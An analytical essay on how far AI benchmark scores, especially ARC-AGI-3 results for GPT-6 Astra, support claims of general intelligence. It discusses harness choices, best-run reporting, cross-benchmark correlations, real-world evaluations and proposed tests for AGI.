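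Chollet had stated the principle more than a month before ARC Prize published Astra's results, and ARC Prize kept the less flattering score and published all twelve runs. These facts ease the suspicion that arises when a test maker changes its rules after a developer complains and then announces that developer's record.

### Comparisons across harnesses

Much of the press coverage missed this distinction. TNW writes that the most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, and admits that its own launch report made the same comparison. The 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter and the 7.8% from the Standard harness. With both models on the Standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, an eightfold rise instead of a thirteenfold one. Some coverage was more careful, such as Buntz (2026), whose launch-day headline put the Standard score first: *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on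 interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

There is no matching pair of scores for the Provider Adapter. The nearest figure is Sol's 38.3% with OpenAI's settings, but it comes from the public games, while Astra's score comes from the semi-private ones. It is unclear which set is easier, because *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as significantly harder, while ARC Prize's testing policy now calls the public set harder than the semi-private one. Sol's scores of 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones fit the paper's description better. The Decoder's headline comparison from July, in which Sol's 38.3% beats Opus 5's 30.2%, mixes the two sets as well as two harnesses.

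Later models have joined Astra near the top. As of late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the harness. Readers can work out the harness for some older entries from scores published elsewhere.

| Model | Date in the table | ARC-AGI-3 score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 7.78% | Standard |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 99.95% | Provider Adapter |
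| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 72.44% | Not stated |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | 96.37% | Not stated |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 97.46% | Not stated |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 97.72% | Not stated |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 99.09% | Not stated |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 100.00% | Not stated |

Scores in the column rise from 8% to 100% within two months, but the harness changed along with the model. The later runs that scored above 96% probably also used the Provider Adapter, since Astra scored far below that on the Standard harness. If so, models from three companies can nearly saturate the benchmark when they have a working memory, and the table doesn't show how they compare without it.

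### Settings to fix before the run

A score can support a claim about ability only if nobody chose the test conditions after seeing which ones gave the best result. Testers should therefore settle the harness, tools, reasoning effort, budget and number of attempts in advance, and name them in the report.

The choice of effort level matters even when the scores look almost identical. Astra's six Provider Adapter runs average 98.3%. That is about 1.7 points short of a perfect score, roughly 17 times the best run's shortfall. Failing one game out of 55 lowers the score by 1.8 points, so luck in a single game could account for the whole difference. TNW reports that the draft announcement OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%, the max-effort score, whereas the published version gives 99.9%, the best of the six. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford use the word "benchmaxxing" for re-running evaluations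 under different conditions until the score improves. The term doesn't fit ARC Prize, which published every run, but quoting only the highest score raises the same concern.

Budgets can change a score just as much. ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, and in September its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* said it showed only systems below that limit. Each of the twelve Astra runs cost over $17,000, and ARC Prize does not explain the exception in its analysis. The leaderboard counts unfinished tasks as incorrect. If ARC Prize had played the games one after another and stopped the 99.9% run at $10,000, the score would have been about 53%, assuming every game cost the same. After Claude Opus 4.8 went over the limit, ARC Prize had promised a hard maximum per game. If it applied that maximum to Sol but not to Astra, even the 62.7% and 7.8% scores are not fully comparable.

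A report should define what counts as an attempt and state how many were made. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so its scores don't show how much results would vary on a repeat. Each of the twelve runs also sent the same 55 games to OpenAI's servers, so ARC Prize relies on agreements that the company retains no data to keep each run a first encounter. The "warm" runs behind Bedi's perfect score on the public games were not first encounters. Developers may also swap in another version of the model shortly before release, so a report should identify the exact version tested.

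## Whether scores predict performance elsewhere

Even if testers fix the conditions in advance, a score may not predict performance on other work. Only results from outside the test can show whether it does.

### What a predictive test requires

Suppose the makers of a benchmark believe it measures how quickly a system learns. They first choose an outcome that should depend on learning speed, such as how many mistakes a system makes in its first week with unfamiliar accounting software. They then use each system's score to forecast that outcome, and record the forecasts. Someone who does not know the scores counts the mistakes. Finally, the makers check whether their forecasts were more accurate than those from a simple baseline, such as each system's release date or its scores on other tests.

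The baseline matters because newer models are better at almost everything. Shoe size predicts reading ability among primary-school children, since both increase with age, and a benchmark can predict an outcome in the same uninformative way. A standard measure of what the benchmark adds is

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error of the benchmark's forecasts}}{\text{mean squared error of the baseline's forecasts}}$$

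If forecasts from the benchmark are typically off by 10 percentage points and forecasts from release dates by 11, the skill is 1 − 10²/11², or about 17%. Release dates would then predict performance nearly as well as the benchmark, even though the benchmark might seem an excellent predictor when tested alone. No one appears to have published this comparison for ARC-AGI-3.

### One factor behind most scores

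Researchers have more often studied whether scores on one benchmark predict scores on another. Epoch AI compared the model rankings from about 15 benchmarks. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. Some pairs may have had as few as five models in common, and two unrelated rankings of five models would correlate at 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

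Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden quantities that could explain such correlations. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to the scores of 156 models on 10 well-known benchmarks, and one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), which tests creativity, one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance among 83 models in six domains. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a related method, principal component analysis, and the largest component captured only about half the variance. Researchers also disagree about the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* lists studies that found three, one and two factors, and attributes the disagreement partly to changes over time in the models tested.

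A strong common factor justifies some extrapolation. If it accounts for 75% of the variance in a group of benchmarks, knowing a model's position on the factor halves the typical error in predicting its score on another benchmark in the group, because √(1 − 0.75) = 0.5. If the factor accounts for 50% of the variance, the error shrinks by only 29%.

The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this regularity. According to Epoch AI, it combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model so that people can compare models tested on different benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, reports that this number predicts individual benchmark scores well, except where a model is specialised. According to a reader's notes on the paper, the number also predicts METR's time horizons better than a typical single benchmark does. The median single benchmark explained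 62% of the variation in time horizons (R² = 0.62).

However, all of these are predictions from one test to another. METR's time horizons also come from a fixed suite of tasks, so a score that predicts them well may not predict how a system does in a job.

### Why scores might rise together

Release dates alone could produce correlations as high as Epoch's. If two benchmarks each correlated at 0.85 with release date and had nothing else in common, they would correlate with each other at about 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72. Epoch does not give the correlations with release date, so this explanation is possible but not confirmed. Epoch does warn that release date and training compute strongly affect its figures. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would put models that far apart in the same order.

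Model size could have the same effect. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed results from a public leaderboard and concluded that the dominant factor was probably a proxy for size. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. The dominant factor disappeared, and the new capability estimates predicted unseen benchmarks better than an existing method based on scaling laws. Larger models may still have more general ability, but we cannot tell from the scores whether size improves one ability or many separate ones.

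Epoch describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, developers improve many unrelated abilities separately because customers want all of them. AI history contains examples of both. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, while early large language models overtook specialised programs on many language tasks just by learning to predict web text.

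The second component in Epoch's analysis is slight evidence for the contingent world. Models that score high on it are good at using tools to carry out tasks but relatively poor at vision and mathematics. Epoch calls it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models are all versions of Claude. The pattern also matches what Anthropic is known to prioritise. If a single ability determined all the scores, a company's priorities should not produce such a pattern, but the component is only borderline significant.

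Whether a high score supports a claim of AGI depends on whether the deep world or the contingent world is closer to the truth. In the deep world, a high score on one good test is evidence about work that nobody has tested. In the contingent world, it is mainly evidence about work that developers had a reason to train for, and each further ability costs money to add. Epoch suggests checking whether an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual correlates with the main component, but outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model because they haven't seen its training data. A developer could run a more direct test by training a model further on one skill and measuring which others improve.

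Most of these studies also compare models only with each other, whereas a claim of AGI compares a model with people. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human results to Epoch's scale but runs into a problem, because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, and a single scale of difficulty cannot fit both groups. Even if one number ranks the models well, it may not show how close they are to human ability.

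### ARC-AGI's forecasting record

In a section headed "Predictive power", ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* describes the group's earlier benchmark ARC-AGI-1 as the only one of its time to "precisely identify the advent of frontier AI fluid reasoning". It also says that ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 signalled the advances of late 2024 to late 2025 that made coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex commercially successful.

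Part of this record is a prediction made in advance that could have turned out to be wrong. In 2019 Chollet argued that skill gained from training data would not amount to an ability to handle new tasks. Base language models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 after years of scaling.

The claim about reasoning models is closer to hindsight. OpenAI had built o3 before it scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, so the benchmark detected a change that had already happened. FrontierMath also showed the change, since OpenAI announced on the same day that o3 had solved about a quarter of its problems. ARC Prize connected the ARC-AGI-1 scores to coding tools after the tools had succeeded. If reasoning models had transformed tutoring instead, ARC Prize could have cited the same scores as an early signal of that.

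Some systems also score well on ARC-AGI-1 without being broadly useful. The best entry in the 2024 competition scored 53.5%, far above base language models, but its makers had designed it for grid puzzles and it could not replace a coding assistant.

A forecast would have needed a date and an outcome. In December 2024, ARC Prize could have predicted, for example, that within a year models scoring above 75% on its benchmark would complete twice as many real software jobs as equally recent models scoring below 25%. It could then have checked whether scores on coding benchmarks led to the same forecast. One correct forecast would still have been weak evidence, because scores in the series have made only a few large jumps since 2019.

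*ARC-AGI-3* makes one claim that later evidence can test. It proposes that reasoning models can automate work in any field where the base model has enough knowledge and correctness can be checked exactly, and that they will remain limited in other fields.

### Astra's results on other tests

With the Standard harness, the ARC-AGI-3 record for OpenAI's models rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%. If the benchmark mainly measured the factor behind most other scores, those scores should have risen sharply too. But on Epoch's index, Astra scored 167 and the previous leader 165, a gain one tenth the size of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) and GPT-5 (150). *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the spacing on such an index depends on modelling assumptions, so two points near the top may not represent the same improvement as two points lower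 down.

Individual benchmarks vary much more. The table compares Sol's and Astra's scores as odds, because a gain of a few points means more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. A score of 50% has odds of 1 to 1, and 75% has odds of 3 to 1. ARC Prize ran the ARC-AGI-3 tests, and the other figures come from OpenAI's launch announcement.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
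| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% | 20 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% | 8.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% | 6.3 |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 41.4% | 3.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3% | 57.9% | 2.3 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 53.6% | 59.3% | 1.3 |
| LifeSciBench | 59.9% | 60.3% | 1.0 |

OpenAI reports the highest score at any effort level, which tends to make a model look better. But it also published results where Astra loses. Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, compared with 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On a general index by Artificial Analysis, it scored 61.2, compared with 60.9 for Sol and 65.7 for Fable 5.1.

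The jump on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore mostly specific to that benchmark. Practice on similar games could explain it, but so could a real improvement in learning that the other tests hardly measure. ARC-AGI-3 would be redundant if it only repeated Epoch's index, but anyone who defends it on those grounds needs evidence of the new ability outside the benchmark. The best candidates for that evidence are the large gains on Terminal-Bench Science and on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work, although Astra still fails on nearly three-fifths of AutomationBench. OpenAI gives no human scores for either test, so the results cannot show how close Astra is to human level.

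An earlier pair of models provides a small test of whether ARC-AGI-3 scores predict performance elsewhere. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on it and Sol scored 7.8%. In OpenAI's table, Opus 5 leads Sol on 10 of the 11 tests of computer use, professional work and coding for which both have scores, but Sol leads on 6 of 7 tests in mathematics, science, health and cybersecurity. Opus 5 is also the newer model, so predicting that the newer model would score higher would have given the same forecast for every test.

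### Code that passes and code that maintainers accept

Programmers propose a change to a shared project by submitting a pull request, which the project's maintainers accept or send back. SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests instead of maintainers to judge changes. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 pull requests written by five AI models, the most recent being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pull requests covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written the code.

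The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted years earlier, and they accepted only 68%. METR used this as the baseline, so if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's work, its adjusted score was 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores. Roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests would not have been accepted. Some broke other code or didn't fix the problem, while others had poor style or ignored the project's conventions.

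The benchmark score therefore predicted poorly how much code maintainers would accept. Each model had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. Better instructions might also help. When OpenAI tested Astra on another coding benchmark, FrontierCode, it told the model to follow the project's conventions and aim for "clean, mergeable code".

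METR also checked whether the automatic tests had rejected acceptable changes. Among 27 tasks on which the tests had rejected a model's change, maintainers found only one where the change was acceptable. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, which found many unfair tests, because a test can be unfair to some correct solutions and still correctly reject the one a model submitted. The sample is also small, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

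Benchmark scores had already failed to predict another practical outcome. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, although the best models could then solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. METR thinks the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers may partly explain this. Neither study covers the models of late 2026, which may do much better.

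### Research questions without an answer key

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research that is hard to score automatically. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given unfamiliar data. The findings were not online, so an agent could not have memorised them or looked them up.

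Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of credit for using the model, further credit for computing and full access to the web. Researchers from the original teams then graded its two papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering well. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, and people stepped in only for logistics, one software bug and a request for clearer writing. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the original researchers, but the agents dropped these ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Its own AI reviewer rejected every draft, and the agent mostly responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the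 study. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 collaborators for forecasts before showing them any results. The collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix, but the agents did not. So even specialists who knew the models and the set-up misjudged which part of the work would be difficult.

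Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The graders had also spent months on their questions, and no person attempted the same work in six days, so the rejections do not show that the agents did worse than people would have under the same conditions. However, the agents left time and money unused, which suggests that the deadline was not the main problem. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all of the same failures.

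These results fit the proposal in *ARC-AGI-3* that models do well where an exact check exists. A program can check whether code runs, but not whether an experiment settles a research question. The results also suggest a good predictive test for ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark is meant to measure exploration, goal-setting and course correction, all of which the agents lacked. Sol, which repeated the failures, had scored only 7.8% on the benchmark. If ARC-AGI-3 measures these abilities in general, Astra should explore for longer and abandon failing approaches sooner on questions like these.

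### Mollick's trials of Claude Fable 5.2

In November 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a series of open-ended jobs and described the results in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He defines AGI as a system that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do on a computer. This definition excludes physical work and, as he notes, most actual jobs.

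| Job | What Fable 5.2 produced | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a tiny USB keyboard into a game console | Six playable games on the first try, without public instructions | Mollick mentions no fault |
| Launch a business that earns $20,000 a year | A plausible service for equipment sellers, with data from the agendas of 201 local governments | Mollick stopped it before launch |
| Recreate a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941 | A website covering all 35 major works | The first version was joyless and the next attempt childish |
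| Carry out original research | A study of how filing fees affect the number of new companies | 182 pages long, not properly preregistered and not publishable as it stood |

Mollick calls the system "Jagged AGI", meaning that it is close to AGI but still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Simple errors were no longer the main problem. Fable 5.2 corrected the literature site within minutes each time he complained, but it had not noticed the faults itself. The research paper grew so long because the system answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything, much as Opus 4.8 had kept adding caveats.

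Mollick's trials have some advantages over benchmarks, because the jobs were varied and each was a substantial project. But he chose the jobs and judged most of the results himself, and he doesn't compare the results with the work of people given the same instructions. The business never had a customer, so whether it would succeed is unknown. Fable 5.2's own estimate of the chance was 20% to 40%. Mollick also wonders whether some of the faults reflect a difference in taste or his own vague instructions.

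The same model scored 97.7% on ARC-AGI-3. That score may well reflect the skill the model used to work out the undocumented keyboard, but it did not predict that the model would fail to notice that a website was dull or a paper too long.

### The Riemann proof and the driving objection

A larger success outside any benchmark came the same month. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a function closely related to the prime numbers equals zero. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code.

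The proof of the classical hypothesis has passed formal verification. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean and its main mathematical library, certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day later. They confirmed that the code compiles, that it proves the library's standard version of the hypothesis, and that several independent checkers accept it. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), MIT mathematician Sutherland reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. He ran these checks with Anthropic's Claude Code, but dozens of other people also compiled the proof.

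According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no person yet fully understands the proof. As of early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge its $1 million prize.

The proof avoids two common weaknesses of benchmarks as evidence of ability. Claude could not have memorised it, because no proof existed before, and the scorer is about as reliable as a scorer can be. But it is one result in a field where software can check every step, and Alpöge had steered the project towards a promising approach. It is also direct evidence about only one system. The AGI Society raised this point in September about OpenAI's proposed solution to another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations. An internal model more capable than Astra generated that proof, so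 it was not direct evidence of what Astra could do.

Elon Musk drew a much broader conclusion, writing on X on 22 November that superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond that of people, had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that his post named no model and gave no specific evidence.

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that AI still had not reached "level-5" driving, meaning without human help in all conditions. As NDTV (2026) reports, he pointed out that most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while developers have billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training.

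One user answered that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. This is a fair objection to the 20-hour figure, since Chollet's measure of intelligence also takes into account what a learner already knows. But 17 years contain only about 100,000 waking hours, so billions of hours of driving data are still at least 10,000 times as much. Another user replied that superhuman self-driving cars already carry paying passengers and that the "level-5" label is irrelevant. That weakens LeCun's claim about what machines can do, but not his claim about how much data they need. A third compared LeCun to people who mocked ChatGPT in 2024 for miscounting the letters in "strawberry", a weakness that proved a poor guide to what later models could do.

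LeCun's objection is strongest against ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which requires learning any human skill as efficiently as a person. It is much weaker against the one in OpenAI's charter, because a system could do most economically valuable work without driving, and it doesn't apply to Mollick's definition, which leaves out physical work. The lack of a level-5 car doesn't show that Claude could not learn to drive, since the companies that build self-driving cars use different systems.

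LeCun was already using this standard before the proof. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI boss slams Elon Musk* quotes him making the driving argument after Musk predicted that AI could surpass people by 2026. His consistency protects him from the charge of changing his standard as AI improves, but it also means that progress in any other field does not affect his argument.

Six months before the proof, Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini programme, had named more general standards when he said in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026) that models still couldn't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. The Riemann proof is arguably a breakthrough, although a mathematician also worked on it. It doesn't show that Claude can keep learning from experience after its training ends. A person who could prove the Riemann hypothesis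 could almost certainly also learn to drive, but nobody has shown that abilities in AI systems are linked in a similar way.

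## Tests proposed to meet the conditions

If abilities in AI systems can develop separately, a test for AGI has to either check many of them individually or include work too varied for a narrow system to do. Researchers have proposed both kinds of test, and Epoch AI has built a test from unsolved problems.

### A battery of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities. Its list of ten abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from about a century of factor analysis of human test scores. Each ability is worth 10 points.

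| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
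| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy a passage against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The 100-point test proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues samples a much broader range of abilities than any puzzle benchmark. They place the ARC-AGI series under on-the-spot reasoning, so even perfect results on it could earn at most 10 points.

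The choice of abilities and weights is still open to dispute. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the battery leaves out six physical or sensory abilities from a standard version of the theory. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but keeps only five areas and gives sensorimotor ability half the total weight. A system with no body and full marks in the other four areas would score 50% on that scale, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues would deduct nothing for the missing body.

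Adding up the points can also hide a serious gap. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, and they recommend publishing the ten separate scores. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, GPT-5 would have scored zero.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the battery with a fixed list of abilities from a source its makers cannot revise, but objects that the weights, the method of adding up scores and the memory conditions are still discretionary. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long context windows (the text a model can consider at once) and external search as "capability contortions", workarounds that hide a missing ability. A tester who forbids these workarounds might give a current system 0 out of 10 for long-term storage, while one who allows them might give it most of the points.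 Hendrycks and colleagues reasonably object that the workarounds become expensive and break down when a task takes weeks, but a memory test that lasted for weeks would reveal those problems without banning the workarounds.

The battery meets the condition of independence from training better than a fixed data set does. Hendrycks and colleagues publish task descriptions with a few examples, and expect testers to use the best questions available at the time. They advise rewording questions or writing similar but distinct ones in case a developer has trained on the originals. Rewording alone is a weak precaution, since it missed about three-quarters of the effect in Opoku and Banahene's leak experiment. Similar questions can also fail if developers have trained on the format, and many of the psychological tests in the battery have well-known formats.

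A tester would also need to know how people score. A total of 100% represents mastery of everything in the battery, which Hendrycks and colleagues say is more than a college degree implies, so many graduates would presumably fall short of it. In *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right*, Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault want the full range of human scores published for every benchmark. They point out that a model scoring 20% above the average person might be ahead of 60% of people or nearly everyone.

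Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault also argue that a test which measures intelligence properly in people will work for models. They consider the score of 136 that OpenAI's o3 got on a Norwegian Mensa test absurd, and blame it on flaws in IQ tests. Their argument is too optimistic, because trials on people can only reveal flaws that affect people. Nearly everyone who takes an IQ test can remember taking it the next day, so its designers had no reason to check whether test-takers could.

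Nobody has established that the total predicts much outside the battery. Hendrycks and colleagues say that it does not directly predict automation, because they set out to measure mental abilities rather than economically valuable know-how. The published scores are also old. In November 2026, *A minimal dynamical model* still relied on the 2025 figures, which do not cover Astra. Fortune (2026) reports that a newer Google DeepMind framework also divides general intelligence into ten areas.

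### Ten tasks, of which eight must succeed

In December 2024 Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks and agree that success on eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if not, Brundage gives $20,000. The bet favours Brundage only if the chance of success is above 91%.

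| Who could be expected to do them | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; discuss a new novel beyond its literal text; write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code to a plain-language specification |
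| The most accomplished people | Write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality discoveries; turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

The list covers a wide range of mental work and, like the battery, leaves out physical tasks. But the pass mark is well above ordinary human ability. The first two groups contain only six tasks, so a system must also succeed at two or more of the last four to pass, which hardly anyone could do. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI.

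Because the bar is so high, passing is stronger evidence for AGI than failing is against it, which is the reverse of the usual case. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is AGI at the level of an educated adult, that such an AGI would pass 10% of the time, and that other systems would pass 1% of the time. A pass then raises the chance of AGI from 10% to about 53%, while a failure lowers it only to about 9%. Someone who cites the list to show that AGI has not arrived therefore needs a definition of AGI that requires exceptional ability.

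Developers have known the ten tasks since 2024 and can prepare for them. This does limited harm, because a newly released film or an undiscovered scientific result cannot be in the training data. The bet also allows some tailoring, with a suggested limit of $1 million of computing and 10 person-weeks per task, as long as developers do not use ten completely separate systems. This is generous for a test of generality, because a system that needed $1 million of preparation for each new kind of work would not meet ARC Prize's requirement to learn as efficiently as a person.

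Marcus himself, writing with Quattrociocchi and Capraro in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that AGI originally meant flexible competence and transfer to new situations, not success on "fixed or curated task batteries". The ten tasks are a fixed list, although most require new material each time. Success at eight would be stronger evidence of generality if the judges added a few unannounced tasks.

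The tasks are close to real work, so their results are better evidence of performance elsewhere than results on a puzzle. However, the judges have broad discretion, and two panels could easily disagree about which screenplays deserve an Oscar. Only the proof task has a proposed number of successes, which is 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. By the calculation used for 55 passes, that result would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

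Commenting on Astra's release, Marcus said that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks (reproduced in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*). Three days after the release, he estimated that Astra might complete one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026). That estimate comes from a party to the bet, not from its judges. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November is a candidate for the discovery task, but a mathematician steered that project, and the bet requires "little or no human involvement".

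### Work set by a judge

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposes the Turing-AGI Test in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026). Nobody knows the tasks beforehand. The test-taker, either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-calling software. A judge designs several days of work, which might begin with training as a call-centre operator and continue with real calls and regular feedback. The system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

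Turing's original test asked whether a judge could tell a machine from a person in a text conversation. Ng points out that in the Loebner Prize, a contest based on that test, programs gained from imitating human typing errors. Ng's version of the test rewards useful work instead. He also argues that developers end up tuning their models to any published test set, at least indirectly, whereas a judge can probe wherever a system might be weak.

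The main strength of this design is that its tasks are independent of the system's training. It would be stronger if the developer had to freeze the system before the judge wrote the tasks. The developer could then make no changes, but the system could still learn from the training period, as a new employee does. A company could prepare its model for remote work in general, but that would be a legitimate way to acquire the ability under the definition in OpenAI's charter.

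The sampling is weaker than it looks, because each assignment covers only one job. A system that handles calls well might be bad at bookkeeping. Judges would also tend to choose work they understand. A tester who wants to support a claim about the whole economy should therefore draw occupations at random from official records and find a judge for each. Even then, the test would cover only work that people can do at a computer.

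Repeating the test takes 275 working days for the human comparison alone (55 assignments of five days each), which is more than a year of one person's time. The tester cannot shorten the assignments much, because they have to be long enough to show whether a system can recover from its mistakes.

"As well as a skilled human" needs a more exact definition too. If a system and a professional are equally good, the system will do better only about half the time. With 55 comparisons, chance could shift that share by about 13 percentage points either way. The tester should therefore decide in advance how far below the professionals a system may fall and still pass. Ideally, the graders would not know who did the work.

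Mollick's trials of Claude Fable 5.2 were broadly similar, but he did not have professionals do the same jobs for comparison. A test with that comparison would probably predict performance in desk jobs better than a conventional benchmark, because a few days of a job resemble the rest of it. Testers would have to follow systems at work to check whether success over a few days predicts success over a year.

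### Competitions with new problems

A competition also uses unseen tasks but gives them to many contestants at once. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) define a competition as a task with an objective scoring rule that independent teams attempt in parallel within a limited time. They wrote the paper while working at Kaggle, which runs such competitions, so they had an interest in the conclusion.

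Sculley and colleagues think that a test of a modern AI model should exclude any task too similar to something the model has already encountered. Traditional machine learning instead draws training and test examples at random from the same population, so the two sets can be very similar. The proposal suits ARC Prize's definition, which concerns new skills. It suits OpenAI's charter less well, because excluding all familiar tasks would also exclude the routine part of most jobs. The paper also doesn't specify how similar is too similar, which outsiders would find hard to judge without seeing the training data.

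Sculley and colleagues propose treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone puts it online or sends it to a model over a network. By this rule, the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 had leaked before Astra played them, because ARC Prize had already sent them to OpenAI's servers. The rule is strict, but it means the tester doesn't have to rely on a company's promise not to store the queries.

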